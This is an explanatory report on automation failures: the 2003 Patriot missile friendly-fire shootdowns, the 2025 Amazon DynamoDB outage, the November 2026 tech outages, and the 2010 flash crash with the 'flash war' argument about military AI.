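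The older system, the Architecture Evolution Plan, still commands all the GPS satellites. Via Satellite (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin received a $105 million contract for it in April 2026. The Space Force says it has improved the system step by step over the past ten years and will keep doing so. It did not say in its announcement whether those improvements include the further protection against bad UTC data that the programme office was considering after the 2016 error.

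## Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the batteries' software reported enemy missiles. Three airmen died. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

### From radar track to launch

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a guide to the system by the think tank CSIS. The radar tracks each object it detects, and software classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so they threaten the battery itself.

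The Patriot software classifies an object by its flight path and other characteristics, including its response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The battery sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply with the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is ambiguous, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with failed equipment will send one.

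*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of operation. In semi-automatic mode, the nearest thing to manual control, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. The mode therefore determines whether the battery fires when the operator does nothing, and the same choice of rule decided the outcome in Hamilton's drone story.

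Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were far fewer objects that software could mistake for a missile. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception.

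### Three incidents in under two weeks

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British Board of Inquiry:

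- **Classification.** The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide. The descending Tornado met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- **Identification.** The battery sent an encrypted IFF signal and got no answer. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try the simpler unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it.
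- **Links to command.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
- **Time and training.** The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. Had they waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

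The crew had followed the rules for self-defence. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause (Caplin (2004)). The Board counted the missing unencrypted code among the causes, but if the power failure had disabled all the Tornado's IFF equipment, loading that code would not have saved the aircraft.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot thought the battery was an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) quotes a pilot who complained, "We had no idea where the Patriots were", and said that their radars regularly locked on to friendly aircraft.

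After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode.

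There was no ballistic missile. As the interceptor neared the position where one was expected, it switched on its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead and hit it, killing the pilot. Because of the standby arrangement, an order that did not sound like an order to fire had launched the interceptor.

The Air Force then forbade Patriot crews to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively put Patriot out of action, because permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. The failure was large-scale because the mistakes deprived the coalition of a defence on which many units depended, although no more Iraqi missiles came after the order.

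### Why most "missile" labels can be wrong

As context for the two shootdowns, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reported that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the main campaign, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged.

Suppose that the software recognises all nine missiles and wrongly labels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile (this rate and those below are invented). Over 41,000 friendly flights, it would produce 41 false missile labels along with the nine true ones. Only 18 per cent of the 50 missile labels would be right, even though the software would classify 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly. At least half the missile labels would be right only if the software mislabelled no more than nine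 of the 41,000 flights, or about one in 4,600.

Each flight could also pass several batteries. With 41,000 flights and about 60 batteries in the theatre, there were up to 2.46 million pairings of a flight with a battery. If batteries mislabelled an aircraft as a missile in even one of every 100,000 pairings, there would have been about 25 false labels, compared with nine real missiles.

The table compares a loose and a tight threshold for the "missile" label in the Iraq war and in an imaginary heavy attack with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights.

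| Threshold | Iraq, 2003 | Heavy missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches every missile, mislabels 1 flight in 100 | 0 missiles missed, 410 flights mislabelled | 0 missiles missed, 10 flights mislabelled |
| Tight: catches 90% of missiles, mislabels 1 flight in 10,000 | About 1 missile missed, 4 flights mislabelled | 100 missiles missed, probably no flights mislabelled |

Under the loose threshold, 99 per cent of "missile" labels are right in the heavy attack, but only 2 per cent in Iraq. Tightening the threshold in Iraq keeps about 406 flights from being mislabelled as missiles, while about one more missile is missed. In the heavy attack, the same change keeps 10 flights from being mislabelled, while 100 more missiles are missed. The Defense Science Board did not do this arithmetic but reached a similar conclusion, that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile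 attack and were a poor match for the war in Iraq.

A high share of false labels is not enough to judge the system, because mistaking an aircraft for a missile and missing a real missile can do very different amounts of harm. The coalition feared chemical warheads, and one that got through might have killed far more people than the loss of an aircraft. None of the nine missiles did any damage, and the Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. This argument is much weaker for the Tornado. The software had labelled it an anti-radiation missile, which would have threatened mainly the battery, and the Board's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with such a weapon. If there were no such attacks, every anti-radiation missile label was false.

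The true rate of false labels is not public. The number of wrong engagements is known, though sources count them differently. Hawley counts two wrong engagements out of 11, which fits the nine missiles and two aircraft. Ding counts three out of 12, but that includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery was the target.

The people who set Patriot's classification criteria tried to catch every missile, whatever its type, and gave too little weight to friendly aircraft. This resembles the mistake of leaving something out of an optimiser's score, which can lead the optimiser to sacrifice it. The shootdowns are not examples of that failure, though, because Patriot's classifier applied a set of criteria and did not search for a high-scoring plan.

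### Did the crews trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output over other evidence. Hawley, who led the Army's study of how crews had worked with the system, reports that unwarranted reliance on automation was a major contributor to the shootdowns. The British Board and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had trained operators to trust the system.

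This is good evidence that crews tended to believe the software, but weaker evidence that this tendency caused the first shootdown. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence that the label was wrong. The aircraft had not answered the IFF signal, and the equipment that might have shown them a friendly flight was still in transit. An alert and sceptical crew could have waited for the track to change, but this crew believed a missile was coming straight at them.

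In the F/A-18 case, confusion about the mode led to the launch, but automation bias could explain why nobody aborted the interceptor afterwards. An Army board of inquiry found that there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and that the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. A firmer answer about automation bias would require an experiment in which some crews saw the label and others saw only the underlying data.

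The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that crews should question the software, but he doubts that people can supervise it reliably for long periods. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Too little trust in the software is also dangerous, because operators who insist on checking every track could be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once.

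### Operators, complexity or the way the Army bought software

Operator error explains less about these shootdowns than the other causes do. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules and training, and the officer in the F/A-18 case did not have in mind a setting that affected what his order would do. Better training might still have helped. Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews, and a later Army inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much with so little time and information. The British findings on the Tornado support Hawley's view, since a Patriot crew that waited, or had a wider view of the airspace, would probably have avoided the mistake.

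A second explanation is that the shootdowns were "normal accidents", which complex, fast-moving systems eventually produce whatever their operators do. The false track in the F/A-18 case fits this explanation best. Ding writes that Patriot radars working close together could create such "ghost tracks", and that this would have been hard for designers to discover. But some of the trouble was foreseeable. Hawley had warned in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself says only that specialists can predict the kinds of error, but not their timing or number.

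Ding's own explanation starts with how the Pentagon bought software years before the war. Officials usually wrote the requirements first, a contractor then designed and built the system, and soldiers tried it only near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on one early Patriot control panel could have changed the settings, but the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

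The best evidence for this view is that tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. According to Ding, citing a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, nobody corrected the problem or covered it in training. Ding also cites the opposite kind of failure, from 1991, when a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's timing became less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without a restart.

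Some of the problems in 2003 had causes other than software acquisition. The battery's communications equipment was delayed, the Tornado's transponder broke, and the route home was planned without regard to the Patriot batteries. Ding connects the IFF failures to Patriot's development by its contractor, Raytheon, but the Defense Science Board described identification as a problem that went beyond Patriot. Encrypted IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

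The evidence for Ding's remedy of involving users from the start is also limited. His example of success is a planning tool that Kessel Run, an Air Force software team, adapted within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. He acknowledges that this was one mission and that the consequences of a mistake were different.

The acquisition process best explains why known faults remained when the war began, but the Tornado would not have been lost without failures of equipment, training and planning that night as well. The Army later added checks to its firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's labels. Hawley wrote in 2017 that tests of Patriot upgrades still produced similar incidents.

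### One fault in many batteries

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the damage from a faulty weapon depends on the task it performs and on how long it runs before somebody corrects it. A person who must approve each shot can stop the weapon after the first mistake. Without that check, it might keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type would have the same fault, so many could fail at once.

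Suppose a fault makes a battery fire on a friendly aircraft once every 30 minutes on average, and commanders need 15 minutes to notice and stop it (these figures are also invented). One battery would fire 0.5 times on average before the order arrived. Forty batteries with the same fault, about the number the United States deployed in 2003, would fire 20 times on average.

The Patriot batteries in Iraq shared a weakness, but the resulting failures did not repeat faster than people could react. More than a week passed between the shootdowns, and commanders intervened after the first. To be fired on, a friendly aircraft had to match the criteria for a missile and also fail to identify itself, which was a rare combination. However, the intervention did not correct the software's labels, and the second accident came from a different false track.

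A human check also protects less than Scharre's argument implies if every crew has learned to accept the same label, because forty crews with the same training and display could all approve the same mistake.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran campaign

No published finding attributes the friendly-fire losses of the 2026 Iran campaign to automation. Early on 2 March, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation.

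Some observers suspected a Patriot battery. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the losses to the dangers of AI weapons but conceded that they were still unexplained. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, which would rule out a Patriot (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Central Command declined to comment. In December, Abraham's *Iran war* (2026) still described the losses as "apparent friendly fire".

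On 4 December the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses this phrase in place of "friendly fire". The phrase does not identify a particular cause, and the full investigation is continuing.

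The Navy has finished its inquiry into an earlier case in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the inquiry found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

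## The 2025 Amazon cloud outage and automated maintenance

On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon's own maintenance programs erased the network address of one of its databases. Engineers had no chance to overrule the programs, unlike the Patriot crews, who had about a minute to overrule their software. The database was still running, but other computers could no longer find it. The trouble spread to many other services and lasted about 14 and a half hours.

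Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out computers, storage and software over the internet from data centres grouped into regions. The outage began in the Northern Virginia region with a database service called DynamoDB, which many of Amazon's other services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is the fullest account and gives times to the minute, but outsiders cannot check most of it.

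### The Planner and the Enactors

A computer that needs DynamoDB first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which supplies a numerical address. These addresses belong to load balancers, which spread incoming requests across many servers. Load balancers break down and Amazon adds new ones, so the directory entries have to change often. A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of entries in each region.

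Amazon divided this work between two kinds of program. The DNS Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan, which listed the load balancers for each entry and the share of traffic each should receive. The DNS Enactors then changed the directory to match it. Three Enactors did the same job independently in separate zones, so that updates would continue if one failed.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated the entries one by one, retrying any entry that another Enactor was updating until it succeeded. Each change was all-or-nothing, so two Enactors could not leave an entry with a mixture of two plans. But nothing guaranteed that the last plan written would be the newest.

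### How the address disappeared

On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers below are invented, but the sequence follows Amazon's account:

1. The slow Enactor picks up plan 10 and checks it against the last plan applied, which is plan 9. Plan 10 is newer, so the Enactor starts work, but delays hold it up at several entries.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans and reaches plan 30.
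3. A fast Enactor picks up plan 30 and quickly applies it to every entry.
4. The fast Enactor starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, the slow Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main entry and replaces plan 30 with plan 10. It does not repeat its earlier check.
6. The clean-up deletes plan 10. DynamoDB's main entry now depends on that plan, so the entry becomes empty.

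The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply later plans. Engineers had to repair the entry by hand because the automation could not.

This was a race condition, a software fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. If the slow Enactor had reached the entry a little earlier, the fast one would have overwritten plan 10 with plan 30, and deleting plan 10 would have done no harm.

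AWS describes the interaction as unlikely, but software that runs continuously has many opportunities to fail in an unlikely way. Suppose the Enactors apply a plan once a minute and each run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing this failure (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.999999⁵²⁵⁶⁰⁰, or about 41 per cent. A day-long test would have about a 0.14 per cent chance of revealing the fault.

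Each part of the automation had a sensible purpose. The Planner directed traffic away from broken equipment, the spare Enactors kept updates running if one failed, and the clean-up removed plans that should no longer have been needed. But the spare Enactors also made the collision possible. A single Enactor would have avoided it, but its failure would have stopped all updates.

The outage is evidence that working parts can interact harmfully when no program is searching for the harmful result. It does not support the argument from ordinary optimisation, which requires that the sacrifice raise the optimiser's score. The Planner's work resembles optimisation, since it distributes traffic according to the health and capacity of the load balancers, but Amazon reports no fault in its plans, and an empty entry would not have improved any measure of traffic flow.

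### Why the repair took most of a day

Engineers restored the directory entry in less than a fifth of the outage's total length. The table gives the main events in Pacific time.

| Time | Event | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's main entry becomes empty | 0 |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the cause | 50 min |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the directory | 2 h 37 min |
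| 2:40 a.m. | Customers can reach DynamoDB again | 2 h 52 min |
| 5:28 a.m. | New virtual servers begin to start | 5 h 40 min |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard on load balancers | 9 h 48 min |
| 1:50 p.m. | Virtual servers return to normal | 14 h 2 min |
| 2:20 p.m. | Amazon's last main services recover | 14 h 32 min |

Part of the first delay occurred because engineers had to repair some of Amazon's own tools before they could continue. Staff at ARPANET and Rogers had a more severe version of this problem, because they needed the failed network itself to carry out the repairs.

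The next problem was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software keeps a "lease" on each physical machine and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

When DynamoDB came back, the management software tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that requests expired before the software could finish them. Each expired request added another to the queue, so the software stopped making progress. Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the management computers, which emptied the queues.

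New servers could then start, but the software that connected them to the network also had a backlog. Many had no working connection when load balancers began sending them test messages. Some tests failed even though the equipment was healthy, so the testing system removed it from service and put it back when the next test succeeded. This switching overloaded the testing system and triggered an automatic safeguard, which took more capacity out of service. Engineers switched the safeguard off, and the connection errors stopped.

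Amazon's support site failed in a different way. It moved to another region as designed, but the program that supplied account data returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. The designers had enabled the site to bypass that program only if it did not respond.

### Who lost service

The outage began at 7:48 a.m. British time on Monday. The Sun Malaysia reported that it disrupted Lloyds Bank, Bank of Scotland and the telecoms companies Vodafone and BT, and that Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received more than 4 million complaints. The messaging app Signal was unusable for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) reports that the outage also affected Amazon's doorbell cameras and smart speakers.

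Call centres that used Amazon's telephone software had trouble until 1:20 p.m. Pacific time, more than 13 hours after the outage began. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and some staff could not sign in. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services*, a minister said the outage had affected Britain's tax authority, the Home Office, the driver licensing agency and the department that pays benefits and pensions. The health department knew of no effect on the National Health Service, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025).

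These effects make the outage a large-scale failure. The German broadcaster DW called it the most significant internet disruption since the 2024 failure at the security company CrowdStrike.

### Would a person have done better?

A person would probably have noticed that the new entry for a major database was blank, but could also have made the original mistake. A technician might check a plan in the morning, get called away and apply it in the afternoon, after a colleague had installed a newer one. The long gap between check and change was unusual for the Enactor, but people work slowly enough that it would be normal for them.

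They also could not do the routine work. If a service had 200,000 entries and a technician needed one minute for each, a single round of updates would take 3,333 hours. An error rate of one in 10,000 would leave 20 wrong entries per round. (The time and error rate are invented.)

Manual changes have caused equally serious outages, including the one at Rogers in 2022, although an automated risk rating contributed to that one. A few well-known disasters cannot show whether people or programs are more reliable. That would require comparing failure rates for similar changes on similar systems.

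In the Amazon outage, engineers did what the automation could not. They recognised an unfamiliar situation, ignored misleading test results and switched off a safeguard that was making things worse. But they took 50 minutes to find the first fault and several hours to deal with its consequences. A simple automatic check could have prevented the outage. The slow Enactor could have compared plan numbers again at the moment of writing, or the clean-up could have checked that a plan was not in use before deleting it.

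Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove when tests failed, and to slow incoming work when queues grew long. The worldwide shutdown suggests that other regions had the same defect, and spreading a service across several regions does not protect it from a defect they all share.

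### Military use of commercial clouds

The US military buys cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle under its main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which has a ceiling of $9 billion. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk (2025), a Pentagon official said in 2025 that about half of the $2.7 billion ordered so far was for unclassified work, 30 per cent for classified work and 10 per cent for top-secret operations. He did not account for the rest. MeriTalk reported that orders later passed $3.9 billion. In September 2026 the Pentagon sought offers for a further contract worth up to $21.6 billion, according to *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026).

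Spending does not show which military functions would stop if a cloud failed. The clearest public example in command and control is Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), which combines radar and other data into a single picture for NORAD's air defence sectors. *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), says that CBC2 includes automated decision aids and replaces an older system at American and Canadian sites. The Air Force had delivered it to all those sectors by September 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). But DOT&E reports that the Air Force postponed an operational assessment that year because the software was immature, so crews may not have depended on it even after delivery.

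CBC2 uses commercial cloud services. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force’s $1.4B ‘Cloud One’ Contract* lists it as a customer of a marketplace that resold cloud computing from the same four companies. Its contractor, SAIC, built it with Amazon as 16 "hybrid" environments that combine cloud services with local hardware, according to SAIC's *Defending America at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). Local hardware might keep a site working after it loses access to the cloud, but SAIC's promotional account is poor evidence of how much would keep working.

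The Department of the Navy announced in June 2026 that it would buy from all four companies, under a contract that covers every classification level. It said private infrastructure and dedicated connections reduced the risk of depending on a single point. Those measures protect against some failures of the public internet. Four suppliers help during an outage only if a system can move between them, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that software built for one provider may need re-engineering to run on another.

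Separation between regions can also be incomplete. During the October outage, some customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not sign in anywhere in the world, because the software looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Amazon called this a defect. A military customer with computers in another region could have a similar dependency without knowing it.

There is no public evidence that the outage affected a military command system. Lord Leong, the minister answering questions in the House of Lords, said he was not aware of any effect on British forces and promised to write with an answer. Neither Amazon's account nor the Pentagon's public documents on its cloud contracts mention any effect on American forces. That is weak evidence of no effect, since the Pentagon might not disclose a problem in a classified system. Navy Federal confirmed disruption in American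 Banker's *Navy Federal, Truist, Chime among victims of AWS outage*, but it is a credit union and not part of the Navy.

### The November 2026 outages

A military intelligence agency did lose an internal network a year later, during routine maintenance. It was one of several prominent failures within a week, which Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe:

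- On 11 November Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide. The company found a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.
- On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years.
- On 16 November a software bug delayed transactions at the bank JPMorgan Chase.
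- On 17 November an internal update interrupted some of Apple's services, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost NSANet, which its staff use to exchange classified information.

The NSA at first mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the agency had been patching flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, and that some systems had not restarted as expected. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the disruption lasted three days and that, according to sources, it had not harmed intelligence operations. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that managers staggered staff arrivals because logging in put the greatest load on the network. As at Amazon, too many users or machines reconnecting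 at once could have slowed the recovery.

AI contributed to this indirectly. AI tools had helped to find serious flaws in PHP the month before, and attackers could exploit them until organisations installed the patches. Clayton said that AI had made it quicker to scan systems for such weaknesses. Senator Mark Warner said that this created pressure to patch systems immediately, "often all at once", although they were not built for that pace, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). One of Matishak's sources confirmed the connection with PHP, but Matishak reported that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw that prompted the NSA's maintenance.

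Officials found no link between the outages and no sign that an attack had caused them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "completely unrelated". Hurried patching could still have contributed to the separate failures, but the public evidence for it is limited to the NSA. Microsoft's faulty fix dates from the summer, before the PHP alert, and the company said that neither AI nor AI agents had caused its outage.

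Installing a patch on a few machines first gives staff a chance to find problems before they spread, but it leaves the other machines exposed for longer. A trial may also miss the problem, as Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for months after installation began.

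## The 2010 stock market crash and the idea of a "flash war"

Unlike the outages of November 2026, which were apparently unrelated, the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 involved trading programs with different owners affecting one another. The market collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Some writers on military AI think opposing armed forces could escalate a conflict in the same way, and call this a "flash war".

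### A sale without regard to price

The federal regulators of futures markets and share markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. Their staffs released the main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the staffs' account at length in *The Flash Crash*. The account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

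At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with prices already falling and buyers becoming scarce, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program that placed the orders was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

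At first, the buyers were other investors and high-frequency traders, which are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much. These firms were soon selling the contracts to one another. In 14 seconds shortly before the market reached its lowest point, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The high volume made the market look busy, although hardly anyone was buying contracts to keep.

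By 2:45:28 p.m. the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no sale could go through. When trading resumed the price steadied, and by 3:08 p.m. it was almost back to its earlier level.

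Some individual shares still collapsed after the pause. The consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, more than three minutes after E-mini trading had resumed, and was back at $39.51 a minute later. These prices come from Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a separate paper also called *The Flash Crash*. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled such trades.

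### How the selling could speed itself up

A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume can drive itself to sell faster, because its own sales count as volume. Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the first sale (these figures are invented). Then

sales this minute = 0.09 × (10,000 + *k* × sales last minute)

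| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | Sales in minute 1 | Sales in minute 5 | Sales in minute 10 | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 6 | 900 | 1,867 | 1,952 | 40 minutes |
| 12 | 900 | 5,280 | 13,038 | 11 minutes |

Sales level off if 0.09 × *k* is less than 1, so *k* must be 11 or lower. At 12, they keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The real program averaged about 2,700 contracts a minute up to the pause. The calculation ignores price, as the program did. A human broker would probably have slowed down as the price fell, and a price limit in the software would have had a similar effect.

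The selling program followed a fixed rule and did not search for the best plan, so it was not much of an optimiser. The high-frequency traders' programs came closer, because each protected its owner's profits by getting rid of contracts quickly, regardless of the effect on the wider market. ARPANET's nodes behaved similarly in the 1980s, when they all switched to the same uncrowded line and crowded it. However, ARPANET had one operator, whose engineers could change how every node scored its lines, while the trading programs belonged to competitors who kept their methods secret.

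The crash does not fit the argument from ordinary optimisation well, because in that argument the harm raises the optimiser's score, but in the crash the seller was among those who lost money. In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen found that such an event can be extremely expensive for a large seller.

### The dispute over the cause

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader, in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of "spoofing", which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. His program displayed four to six very large sell orders at a time but kept them a few price levels away from the best offer, so that nobody would accept them. According to the CFTC, it ran for more than two hours before the crash and put nearly $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini.

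The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, puts Sarao's orders at 20 to 29 per cent of all E-mini sell orders and his profit that day at $879,018. It says his program ran until 1:40 p.m., apparently Chicago time. If so, he switched it off about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC alleged only that his orders contributed to an imbalance, which contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

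Aldrich and colleagues tested this with a record of every E-mini order in the ten price levels nearest the market, timed to the millisecond by GPS clocks. They found that orders as far from the best price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price movements. They concluded that he was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash and that the regulators' first explanation fitted the data. They could not rule out that some programs had treated his orders as a warning and withdrawn, because outsiders cannot examine those programs.

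Sarao later admitted the allegations, and the CFTC found in an order that he had manipulated the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. His admission is good evidence of what he did, but he was in no position to know what the market would have done without him. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reported that the size of his contribution to the crash was still disputed.

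Menkveld and Yueshen think the crash spread because traders who normally keep prices aligned between markets stopped doing so. In INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they reported that the first shares to lose this alignment were also the first to crash. Their explanation is compatible with the regulators' account, since one large sale could have started a fall that then spread because prices were no longer aligned.

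Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern during the crash. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. If this is right, the crash could have happened without any of their programs malfunctioning.

It is also uncertain whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that trade reports for a large share fund were increasingly delayed as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient, though Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence on this preliminary.

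### The argument for a flash war

Scharre made the comparison in Foreign Policy (2018). Regulators had responded to flash crashes with circuit breakers, which stop trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have nothing similar. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he asked whether military systems might interact so fast that people would struggle to control escalation.

In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) considers such interactions the greatest risk of military AI. A country can test its own systems, but not how they will respond to an opponent's secret ones. Eckersley adds that markets and communications networks can usually recover from a cascade of failures, whereas a war might not be reversible. He attributes the 2010 crash partly to a single trader, which the evidence of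 Aldrich and colleagues makes doubtful. His argument does not depend on that claim, because if an ordinary sale was enough to start the crash, interacting programs are more dangerous than he supposed.

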